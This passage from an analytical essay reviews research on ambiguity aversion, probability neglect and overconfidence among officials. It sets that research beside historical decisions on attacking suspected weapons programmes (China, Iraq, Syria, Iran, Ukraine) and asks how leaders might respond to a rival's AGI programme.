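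Real threats often combine dread and ambiguity. *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks* describes terrorism as a danger for which estimates vary widely and include tiny chances of extreme catastrophe, so either dread or ambiguity could explain a strong public reaction to it. An experiment by Kip Viscusi is hard to interpret for the same reason. Government and industry gave people conflicting information about a risk, and people put more weight on the alarming information, whichever side it came from. Sunstein suggests that they focused on the worst case, but ambiguity aversion would produce the same result. He also accepts that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when people cannot assign probabilities, so a response that is a mistake when the odds are known may be defensible in an AGI race.

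An experiment could separate the explanations by independently varying a threat's probability, the precision of the estimate, and the vividness of the description. Participants would state the largest sure loss they would accept to remove a threat of losing 100 units. The probability of that loss would be about 10% or about 40%. Some participants would see a single figure, and others would see a range extending 10 percentage points either side of it. Half would read a dry description of the threat, and the other half would read a vivid one containing the same facts.

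| Explanation | Chance rises from 10% to 40% | Exact figure becomes a range | Description becomes vivid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | Large increase | Increase | No change |
| Probability neglect | Little change if the description is vivid | Little change if the description is vivid | Increase, especially at 10% |
| Availability | Increase | No change | Increase, with higher estimates of the chance |

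Under the worst-case rule, for example, the acceptable loss would be 10 for an exact 10% and 20 for a range from 0 to 20%. It would be 40 for an exact 40% and 50 for a range around 40%. Someone who neglected probability would give nearly the same answer to all four vivid versions. The researchers would also have to ask participants how likely they thought the loss was, to tell neglect from availability.

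### When an ignored threat becomes alarming

These findings suggest that leaders will tend to ignore a threat nobody has experienced until a description or an incident makes it vivid, and that they may then react strongly whatever its probability.

The evidence for the first stage is moderate. Many people dismiss small risks, but a leader who thinks a rival has a 20% chance of success is not facing a small risk, and the experiments on learning from experience apply only loosely to an event that has never happened. The evidence that a description alone can end the neglect is weaker, because vividness has only a modest average effect.

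The evidence that incidents affect people's choices is stronger, because it includes what people do with their own money. Sunstein notes that the proportion of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then steadily declines as memories fade. A serious cyberattack by an AI system might also make leaders more alarmed about AGI for a time. But the attack would also be evidence about what AI can do, so a stronger response would not by itself prove that leaders were neglecting probabilities.

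The evidence that alarmed people disregard the odds is good for bodily signs of fear but weaker for choices. Nearly all the choices studied were also about paying for protection, which is not dangerous in itself. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, by Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser, argues that this neglect often leads people and governments to take excessive preventive action. That is plausible for insurance and regulation, but a preventive attack could itself have frightening results. A leader who pictures a nuclear exchange more easily than life under a rival's AGI may neglect the odds of escalation and refuse to attack even when escalation is very unlikely.

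People can also become more attentive to the odds when they notice how much money and time protection takes. Sunstein reasoned that frequent travellers would accept less expense and waiting to reduce a small risk of an air disaster, and he cites an unpublished study by Matthew Harrington that found this. An adviser might similarly draw a leader's attention to the odds by describing the possible war as concretely as the rival's victory, but the leader could instead compare only how terrible the two dangers look.

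## Experiments and surveys with officials

Most people in the experiments so far were students or members of the public. Officials who advise on the use of force have more training, better information and more responsibility, so they might handle unknown odds differently. Researchers have tested climate negotiators, actuaries and about 2,000 military officers and civilian security officials. Policymakers and actuaries tend to prefer known odds when they bet on urns or cards, as students do. Security officials judging proposed military action are more willing to wait when analysts disagree. But exact percentages can have the same effect, and many officials are far more confident in their beliefs than the facts justify.

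### Climate negotiators and actuaries

In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) ran Ellsberg's two-urn experiment at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. They interviewed 80 people from 49 countries, including 43 climate negotiators, three of whom were heads of delegation. Most of the others came from campaign groups and research. Participants picked a colour to bet on and chose between the two urns, or said they had no preference. A correct bet was worth €50, though only one participant in 50 would play for real money.

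Of the 80 policymakers, 46 (57.5%) preferred the known urn, 22 (27.5%) were indifferent and 12 (15%) preferred the unknown urn. Among 189 students at Bocconi University in Italy, the corresponding shares were 70%, 21% and 9%. The policymakers were less averse to ambiguity than the students, but a majority still avoided it. The students played for different stakes and had more recent training in statistics, so the gap may not reflect policymaking experience.

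Another choice resembled a briefing in which experts disagree. Participants heard that two experts with excellent records had assessed an urn, and that one thought it held only red balls and the other only black. Of the policymakers, 41 preferred the 50–50 urn, 23 were indifferent, and 16 preferred the disputed urn. Of the 41 who avoided the disputed urn, 34 had also avoided Ellsberg's urn, in which the mix of colors was unknown.

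Difficulty with probabilities does not fully explain this aversion. In a third comparison, a coin toss decided whether an urn would contain only red balls or only black, so a bet on either color had an even chance. Forty-one policymakers correctly treated this urn as equal to the 50–50 one, but 22 of them still avoided Ellsberg's unknown urn.

Actuaries provide a stricter test because they price uncertainty for a living. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, 2023) compared 84 actuaries at an international congress in Berlin, who had an average of 13 years' relevant experience, with 125 Bocconi students. Participants bet on the colour of a card, with a prize of €200 for actuaries and €20 for students, and chose between each bet and a series of sure payments. On average, actuaries valued a bet on a deck of unknown composition 19.0% below a bet on a half-red, half-black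 deck, compared with 19.1% for students.

The two groups differed when the odds were known but complicated. One deck was equally likely to be 25% red or 75% red, so the overall chance of either colour was one half. Students valued a bet on this deck 14% less than the simple bet, while actuaries valued it only 2% less. Expertise seems to have made the actuaries less averse to complexity, but they disliked unknown odds as much as the students did.

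Both studies offered an even chance of winning money, a case in which the fourfold pattern predicts ambiguity aversion. They do not show how officials respond to a small chance of a terrible loss or a large chance of decline.

### Words, numbers and support for action

Leaders rarely receive odds as exact as those for an urn whose contents are known. American intelligence guidelines tell analysts to use phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its staff that it did not condone percentages. Defenders of this practice argue that a number would make a subjective estimate look more scientific than it is, and so make leaders more willing to act.

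In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this argument on 407 national security professionals and 3,017 respondents from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The professionals were taking advanced courses at the National War College and Air University. Most were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

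In the first of two experiments, 208 professionals from the War College and 1,458 online respondents read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Each scenario had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. Some participants saw the odds as phrases and others as percentages. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

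The neutral rescue scenario concerned three American aid workers held by ISIS. It was "likely", or 65% likely, that they were in a particular compound in Syria. If so, it was "very likely", or 80% likely, that special forces could bring them out alive. There was an even chance that ISIS would wound or kill American soldiers. Harm to civilians was "unlikely", or 35% likely. If the raid failed, ISIS would almost certainly kill the hostages.

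Friedman and colleagues based their first hypothesis on ambiguity aversion. If a percentage feels like known odds and a phrase feels like unknown odds, people who dislike ambiguity should be more willing to act on the percentage. The second hypothesis was that numbers would make good odds look better and bad odds look worse, and the third was that numbers would reduce the demand for more information.

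The results contradicted all three. The table shows how average support for action changed when percentages replaced phrases. An asterisk marks a difference statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Scenario and sample | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue, officials | −0.44 | −0.92* | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| Hostage rescue, online | −0.78* | −0.98* | −0.29* | −0.74* |
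| Drone strike, officials | +0.13 | −0.55 | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| Drone strike, online | −0.38* | −0.86* | +0.18 | −0.35* |
| Aid to local forces, officials | +0.23 | +0.19 | −0.36 | +0.09 |
| Aid to local forces, online | −0.13 | −0.45* | −0.27 | −0.26* |
| All scenarios, officials | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| All scenarios, online | −0.39* | −0.75* | −0.16 | −0.45* |

Percentages clearly made the online respondents more cautious, especially in the neutral versions. Among the War College officials, only the neutral rescue scenario produced a significant difference, and their average change across all scenarios was close to zero. Only about 35 officials saw each version in each format, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

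The result for the neutral rescue is unlikely to be a fluke, because it recurred at Air University, where 199 professionals read only that scenario. With percentages instead of phrases, their average support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and their average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Both changes are about half a standard deviation. The study is therefore good evidence that percentages can make officials warier of a raid with middling odds, but weak evidence that they make officials warier of military action in general.

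### Vague wording and ambiguity

These results count against ambiguity aversion only if a vague phrase makes the odds ambiguous. For Ellsberg, ambiguity depends on the information behind an estimate, and in the rescue scenario that information was the same in both formats. Everyone read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information.

However, a phrase leaves the reader unsure which probability the analyst meant. The scale had seven equal steps, with "likely" covering about 57 to 71% and "very likely" about 71 to 86%. A reader who assumed the bottom of both ranges would put the chance of a successful rescue at 41%, and one who assumed the top would put it at 61%. The percentages imply 52%. Someone who applied the worst-case rule to the phrases should therefore have supported the raid more when given the percentages, but average support fell.

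Readers may have understood the phrases more favourably than Friedman and colleagues intended. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a review by Mosteller and Youtz, which found that people usually interpret "likely" as 69%, "very likely" as 85% and "unlikely" as 16%. With those values, the phrases imply a 59% chance of rescue and a 16% chance of harming civilians, compared with 52% and 35% in the numerical version. Percentages could then have lowered support because they conveyed worse odds, whatever the reader's attitude to ambiguity.

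Friedman and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Officials may have considered the risks more carefully when they saw numbers, or they may have been reluctant to base a decision on numerical judgments. Confusion seems an unlikely explanation, because participants who saw numbers were slightly, though not significantly, more confident in their ability to evaluate the uncertainty.

Whatever the cause, a leader who hears that an attack on a rival's AGI programme is "likely" to succeed may be more willing to order it than one who hears "65%", even though the analysts have the same evidence and mean the same thing. The vaguer wording can encourage action by hiding how large the chance of failure is.

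### When analysts disagree

A better test of attitudes to ambiguity keeps the stated probability fixed and varies how well founded it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, did this in August 2016 with 223 professionals at the National War College. They divide analytic confidence into three parts:

- *Reliability of available evidence* is how far a judgment rests on facts about the case and not on the analyst's prior assumptions.
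- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how much informed people could disagree about the probability.
- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the estimate could change with further study.

The three can vary independently. Climate scientists may have detailed simulations but disagree because their models differ. An estimate may rest on speculation but still be the best available before the decision is due.

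Participants considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel because of a reported terrorist plot. Friedman and Zeckhauser varied the probability by 15 percentage points and varied each part of analytic confidence independently. For instance, some participants read that analysts disagreed significantly about whether the hostages were in a compound, while others read that disagreement was minimal.

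Probability, disagreement and responsiveness to new information each had a significant effect on support for action. The effect of reliable evidence was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Disagreement also affected how much participants wanted to wait, but mainly when waiting had little benefit. The table gives average support for delay on a seven-point scale.

| | Further study could change the estimate | Further study would probably not change it |
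|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait if further study could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts agreed. When further study probably could not change it, disagreement among the analysts raised support for waiting by 0.70 points. This second case resembles the comparison between two leaders whose advisers have the same average estimate but agree to different degrees, and the result supports the prediction that ambiguity leads to postponement. These officials wanted to wait even though the analysts expected to learn little, much as Tversky and Shafir's students paid to wait for an exam result they did not need.

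A leader under pressure might not hesitate in the same way. When intelligence officials told President Barack Obama in late 2010 that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, he asked for more information. By the following spring, the officials had exhausted the practical ways to get it, and delay increased the chance that the occupants would leave. Advisers still disagreed about the probability that bin Laden was there, with one putting it at 95% and another at 60%, but Obama ordered the raid. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's account, he stopped waiting because there was little prospect of learning more.

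The effect of disagreement in the experiment might also depend on which option it makes more ambiguous. Doubt about whether hostages are in a compound makes the outcome of a raid harder to predict. Doubt about a terrorist plot makes inaction the more ambiguous option, because doing nothing could end in an attack, while travel restrictions have a fairly predictable cost whether or not the plot is real. This resembles case A, in which an ambiguity-averse leader acts. The main results combine all three scenarios, so they cannot show whether disagreement made officials more willing to restrict travel.

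### Overconfidence

Ambiguity can make leaders cautious only if they notice it. An official who is nearly certain despite thin evidence does not feel that the odds are unknown, and a leader who trusts that official may not either.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured this tendency in 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They took part between 2015 and 2023 while studying at military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States or at the NATO Defense College. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts. Together the officials made 63,130 judgments.

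Statements that officials considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. When officials were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

Friedman scored each estimate by its squared difference from the truth, counting true statements as 1 and false ones as 0. A perfect average is 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they rated more likely were more often true, so they did know something. But their excessive certainty worsened their scores more than their knowledge improved them, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

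Exaggerated certainty can reverse a decision about a preventive attack. Suppose an attack brings a certain loss of 70, and a rival that gains a decisive advantage would cause a loss of 100. An adviser who is 90% sure that the rival will gain it expects a loss of 90 from waiting, and recommends an attack. If such claims come true only 58% of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 58, and the leader should wait. A leader who follows the adviser and attacks shows neither attraction nor aversion to ambiguity, because the adviser's certainty has hidden it.

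The same error can produce complacency. Statements that officials considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. If an attack means a loss of 20, an adviser who gives the rival a 10% chance will recommend waiting, although a 32% chance would favour attacking. These conversions are only illustrations, since officials may not be as accurate about a particular AGI programme as they are on general questions, or may be more so.

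Friedman also found a bias towards false positives, or believing false statements. He gave some officials a question and others its opposite. For example, one group estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and another estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them.

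An official may therefore judge a rival more likely to be close to AGI when asked whether it is close than when asked whether it is still far away. Intelligence services often have to decide whether a threat exists, as American analysts did with Iraqi weapons in 2002, so this bias could lead them to overestimate threats. It could also inflate the estimated chance that a strike will succeed or that a treaty will hold. Friedman advises officials to divide the probability among several possibilities, which makes them less likely to focus on one vivid hypothesis and neglect the rest.

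In their second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked War College officials and online respondents to estimate probabilities themselves. Officials who used percentages had error scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The average distance from 50% was 26 percentage points with numbers and 19 with phrases. Among the more accurate half of the officials, the difference between formats was not significant. Using numbers may therefore lead some people to give estimates that are too extreme, even though it may make those who read the estimates more careful.

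Brief training can improve officials' probability estimates. Friedman showed some officials an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took an average of two minutes to read. These officials averaged a score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not see it (lower is better). Nearly all the improvement came from less extreme answers. The trained group would still have done better by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted.

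Before a decision about AGI, training of this kind could make advisers less certain, which would reveal more of the disagreement among them. If leaders then reacted like Friedman and Zeckhauser's participants, they would be more inclined to wait. Nobody has tested these two steps together.

Official assessments may be more careful than the quick answers in Friedman's surveys. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman suggests that their organisation's procedures may have overcorrected for individual overconfidence. Nicholas Miller found that 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates were very overconfident at first but improved over time. Analysts have no past AGI programmes to learn from, so their judgments about AGI may be less reliable than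 the forecasts that Mandel and Barnes examined.

### From officials to leaders

Researchers can seldom experiment on heads of government, so it matters whether findings from other people apply to leaders. Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that gave the same treatments to political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that only 19 of his 162 comparisons (11.7%) showed a significant difference in how the two groups responded. They found that this result held up in many robustness tests. Kertzer also found that elites and the public held similar foreign policy attitudes once he allowed for demographic differences.

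The studies in this section mostly fit that conclusion. Actuaries were as averse to ambiguity as students. Statements that Friedman's officials considered 80% likely were true 55% of the time, the same rate as in a comparison group from Mechanical Turk. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, did better. Outcomes they rated 80% likely occurred 75% of the time.

A study can fail to find a significant difference between two groups that do differ, especially when the elite sample is small. When percentages replaced phrases, average support across all scenarios fell by 0.45 points among online respondents but only 0.10 points among War College officials. In the neutral rescue scenario, however, the two groups responded almost identically. Laboratory results are therefore a reasonable starting point for predicting the direction of officials' reactions, but a poor guide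 to how large those reactions will be.

The findings may not extend to presidents or prime ministers, because colonels and climate negotiators influence policy but do not carry final responsibility for starting a war. Leaders also decide after discussion with others, and the effect of discussion is hard to predict from research on groups. Friedman notes that discussion among people with different views can reduce individual errors, while discussion among like-minded people can make them worse. A leader whose advisers share the same fear of a rival may hear little of the disagreement that made officials want to wait.

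The choices were also hypothetical or had small stakes. Officials answering a survey know that no hostage will die and no enemy will retaliate. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that such experiments cannot reproduce the pressures of a real decision and are better at isolating the effect of one factor than at predicting overall support for an action. Their scenarios and those of Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser concerned hostages, militants and terrorist plots, whereas a strike on a nuclear-armed state's AGI programme would be far more dangerous.

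The samples are mainly Western, and Friedman warns that his results may not apply to countries such as China, which do not send officials to NATO-linked colleges. In Berger and Bosetti's smaller study, 27 of 36 policymakers from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, preferred one of Ellsberg's urns to the other, compared with 30 of 42 from OECD countries. This suggests that sensitivity to ambiguity is not limited to the West, though it is little guide to how Chinese leaders would judge an American AGI programme.

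## Historical decisions on suspected weapons programmes

Several heads of government have had to decide whether to attack a rival's weapons programme without knowing how advanced it was. Nuclear programmes differ from an AGI race in many ways, but these decisions show how leaders behave when they will have to answer for the result. For each decision, it helps to ask what the leader did not know, which option was the status quo, what made the worst outcome vivid, and what the leader chose and why.

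### China, 1963–64

In the early 1960s the US government knew that China was trying to build a nuclear bomb, but not how fast. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the American debate from declassified documents. Satellites had photographed China only since August 1960, and important sites lay too far inland for spy planes to cover easily. In December 1960 the CIA thought a first test would most probably come in 1963. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes a memo in which Air Force planners warned that it might come in late 1961.

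The consequences of a Chinese bomb were harder still to judge. One adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy thought a test would probably be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy formed this view before anyone in the government had studied the consequences in depth. The status quo was containment and surveillance, but Kennedy looked for an alternative. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

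Kennedy also doubted whether an attack would work. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos against China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach such distant places by air without being shot down. He feared a Chinese bomb, but he also vividly remembered the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that he had authorised in 1961, and he wanted to avoid another. Friedman (2019) writes in *War and Chance* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had given that invasion "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who drafted the phrase later said that the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten, but Kennedy thought they had endorsed the plan.

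Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then gave the government a less alarming estimate, concluding in October 1963 that a nuclear China would remain cautious because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he examined four ways of attacking: an American air raid, a Taiwanese air raid, an attack by agents on the ground and sabotage by an air-dropped team. He warned that the United States might not have found all the targets, that a successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

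On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China test its first nuclear bomb rather than launching an unprovoked attack. They also proposed another spy flight and a new approach to Moscow. Johnson agreed, but the Soviet ambassador again declined to discuss joint action. China exploded the bomb on 16 October. In August, the CIA had thought that China would not test a bomb before 1965, although photographs showed that the test site could be ready within two months. Its analysts had also assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, but it used uranium.

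The request for another flight and the argument about missing targets fit the prediction that ambiguity leads to postponement. But Robert Johnson had also made the danger look smaller, and a leader indifferent to ambiguity might have waited for that reason alone. It is unclear whether the president read more than a short summary of this work. Burr and Richelson give most weight to his determination to avoid a war with China, and think the coming election made restraint more attractive. By September, waiting had also made an attack much less useful, because Chinese workers had assembled the first test device in August and bombing the factories would probably not have prevented the test.

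### Iraq, 2002–03

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress how confident they were in their judgments about Iraq. They had high confidence that Saddam Hussein possessed chemical and biological weapons and was continuing his nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. They had only moderate confidence that he would have a nuclear bomb by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their judgments about when he would use such weapons and whether, in desperation, he would share chemical or biological ones with al-Qaeda. The danger to the United States therefore depended on the most ambiguous question, which was what Saddam would do with the weapons.

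The status quo policy towards Iraq combined sanctions, air patrols and, from November 2002, renewed inspections. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the worst case easy to imagine. In a speech in Cincinnati, President George W. Bush warned that final proof might come as a mushroom cloud.

The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney learned in November 2001 that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, the government had to respond as though it were a certainty. Suskind argues that this approach later guided the administration's policy, including on Iraq.

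Cheney's doctrine is much more aggressive than the worst-case rule. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and estimates of its probability range from 0 to 1%. Under the worst-case rule, the threat counts as an expected loss of 1, so a leader would not accept a certain loss of 20 to remove it. A leader who followed Cheney's doctrine would accept that loss, because the doctrine treats the threat as a loss of 100. Like the precautionary principle taken literally, the doctrine gives no guidance when both options could end in catastrophe.

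However, the public case for war rested on claims of certainty rather than a 1% chance. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. If he and Bush believed this, they did not need the doctrine to justify an attack on those grounds. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended his nuclear programme in 1991. The administration's stated certainty that the weapons existed therefore looks more like the overconfidence found in surveys of officials than a response to acknowledged ambiguity. Worst-case reasoning better describes how the administration treated the possibility that Saddam would use or share such weapons.

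Bush also turned down a chance to learn more. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said he needed months. The invasion began on 20 March. The postponement prediction implies that Bush should have taken the extra months, although keeping a large army in Kuwait through the summer would have been difficult.

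The war may not have seemed ambiguous to him. Administration officials expected order to return soon after Saddam fell, so the losses from an invasion appeared known and bearable, like those from the attack in case A. Some officials had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, said in 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons as the main justification because everyone could agree on it.

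### Syria, 2007

In the spring of 2007, Israeli officials showed the Bush administration photographs of a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush recalls that his intelligence agencies had high confidence that it was a reactor but only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find the other facilities needed to make a bomb. "Low confidence" described the evidence and did not mean that a weapons programme was unlikely. The reactor was badly suited to research or generating electricity, so a military purpose was the most plausible.

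Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the site. Bush told him that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his own agencies called the site a weapons programme. He offered instead to expose the reactor and press Syria to dismantle it. Bush also refused because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing Syria without warning or an announced justification, though he thought the raid itself would be easy (Fuhrmann, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*).

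Israel bombed the reactor in September. Olmert had the same photographs, but a Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States. He also had a deadline, because an attack after the reactor started up could have spread radioactive material. The main unknown for him was whether President Bashar al-Assad would retaliate. Israeli officials thought Assad would be less likely to retaliate if he could pretend that nothing important had happened, and Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018. Assad did not retaliate, and few governments condemned Israel.

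Bush had attacked Iraq after analysts confidently gave him a wrong assessment of its weapons. He later declined to attack Syria, although the analysts' more hesitant assessment was probably right. The contrast suggests that analysts' confidence can influence a leader separately from the likely size of the threat. The comparison is imperfect because by 2007 Bush had two wars to fight, the failure to find weapons in Iraq had damaged his credibility, and Israel was ready to act without him.

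### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. The size of the stockpile was fairly well known, but Iran's intentions were in dispute. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that American agencies did not think Iran was building a weapon. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have one within months. When reporters reminded President Donald Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to a bomb.

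The status quo was a mixture of sanctions and negotiation, with another round of talks due on 15 June. Hamas's massacre of Israelis in October 2023 and Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024 had made the worst case easier to imagine. But an attack had also become easier, because Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence. A leader who had long considered the danger intolerable might have struck in 2025 simply because Israel could now expect fewer losses. This explains the timing better than a change in how Israel's leaders felt about unknown odds.

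The bombing made Iran's programme more ambiguous in some respects. Iran stopped cooperating fully with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. The Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the bombing had delayed the programme by months, while the director of the CIA spoke of years. A leader who attacks because the status quo is ambiguous may find it harder afterwards to judge whether another attack is necessary.

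The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump cited the nuclear programme and Iran's missiles, but he also urged Iranians to take over their government, so the attack is poor evidence about the effect of nuclear fears alone. Iran's restraint in 2025 was a poor predictor of its response to the second attack. In June 2025 it had fired missiles at Israel and, after signalling its intention, at an American base in Qatar. In 2026 it attacked targets across the Gulf and severely disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. More than a decade earlier, Fuhrmann had named closure of the strait as a possible consequence of bombing Iran.

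### Ukraine before the invasion

Ukraine's leaders expected to be attacked, and they also had to decide whether to take disruptive action before they knew what was coming. Russia had massed troops near the border during 2021, and American officials warned of an invasion. President Volodymyr Zelensky played down the danger and did not order a general mobilisation before the invasion, although many theories of war imply that a government in this position will mobilise or even strike first. On the morning of 24 February 2022, the brigade responsible for defending Kyiv was still moving out of its barracks.

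The kind of uncertainty Ukraine's leaders faced may explain this caution. Ukrainian officials doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion, and for a time they feared a coup or an assassination more. Mobilising would have helped against an invasion but could have caused panic and economic damage that would help a coup succeed. Russia could also have kept its troops in place and let Ukraine pay for an indefinite mobilisation. Zelensky said in August 2022 that warning the public would have cost the country $7 billion a month. He also did not know how much help Western governments would send if war came.

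Ukraine had reason to prepare because it could not be sure whether Russia would attack, but preparing also looked dangerous because the form of the attack and outside support were uncertain. Ambiguity aversion could explain why a leader who took the warnings seriously held back. But some Ukrainian officials did not believe the warnings, and disbelief could lead them to hold back even if they were not averse to ambiguity.

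### Responding in small steps

Once the invasion began, the Biden administration faced the related problem of how much it could arm Ukraine without provoking a wider war. Stein (2024), in *Radical uncertainty and pragmatism*, uses "radical uncertainty" for situations in which leaders know neither the probabilities nor all the possible outcomes. Such leaders know less than a bettor drawing from Ellsberg's urns, who at least knows that the ball will be red or black.

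Stein describes several ways leaders respond to uncertainty. They may hide it by turning their beliefs into precise-looking probabilities, or by adopting a simple analogy, as George H. W. Bush did when he likened Saddam to Hitler. They may also put off a decision, either deliberately, in the hope that the problem will become clearer, or out of a kind of paralysis. Stein recommends that leaders admit what they do not know, take a limited step and watch what happens.

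Biden first said publicly that American troops would not fight in Ukraine unless Russia attacked the United States or its allies, and that the United States would not try to remove Vladimir Putin. The administration then supplied Ukraine with portable anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, followed by longer-range rockets, armoured vehicles, Patriot air defences and tanks. At each stage it waited to see how Russia would react. Russia issued threats but did not attack NATO. By mid-2023 the United States and its allies had supplied or promised weapons that they had ruled out in February 2022.

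The administration learned something from each step that passed without escalation, but Stein warns against inferring too much from such successes. A leader may cross an adversary's red line without noticing, and the adversary may not know where the line is until someone crosses it. The approach is also slow, as Ukraine often complained. It could suit export controls or limited sabotage against a rival's programme. A preventive air raid is harder to divide into steps, because after a small first strike the rival would know to hide or disperse whatever remains.

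Stein and Friedman disagree about whether numerical probabilities help in such decisions. Obama said after the bin Laden raid that his advisers' conflicting percentages had disguised the uncertainty. Stein takes this as a warning about subjective probabilities in general. Friedman argues that a leader cannot choose between policies without some view of their chances, so refusing to state the odds only hides the judgment. Both think Obama's advisers handled the problem badly. Stein notes that they confused the probability that bin Laden was at the compound with their confidence in that probability. A briefing that separated the two would partly address both writers' concerns.

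### How the decisions compare

| Decision | Main unknown | Status quo | Vivid worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US on China, 1964 | When China would test; whether an attack would find every target | Containment and surveillance | A nuclear-armed Mao; war with China | Wait |
| US on Iraq, 2003 | Whether Saddam would use or share weapons | Sanctions and inspections | Nuclear terrorism | Invade |
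| US on Syria, 2007 | Whether the reactor belonged to a weapons programme | No use of force | Blowback from another attack | Decline to strike |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Whether Assad would retaliate | No use of force | A hostile neighbour with a bomb | Strike |
| Israel and US on Iran, 2025 | Whether and when Iran would build a bomb | Sanctions and talks | A nuclear attack on Israel | Strike |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | What form an attack would take; how much help would come | Limited preparation | Panic and collapse at home | Do not mobilise |

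Leaders who attacked tended to think they could foresee the results, as Bush did in Iraq and Olmert did in Syria. Those who held back saw more ways for action to go wrong. Ambiguity aversion predicts this pattern if leaders avoid whichever option looks more ambiguous. But attacks that look predictable usually also seem to have smaller downsides, so an ordinary comparison of expected downsides would often lead to the same choices.

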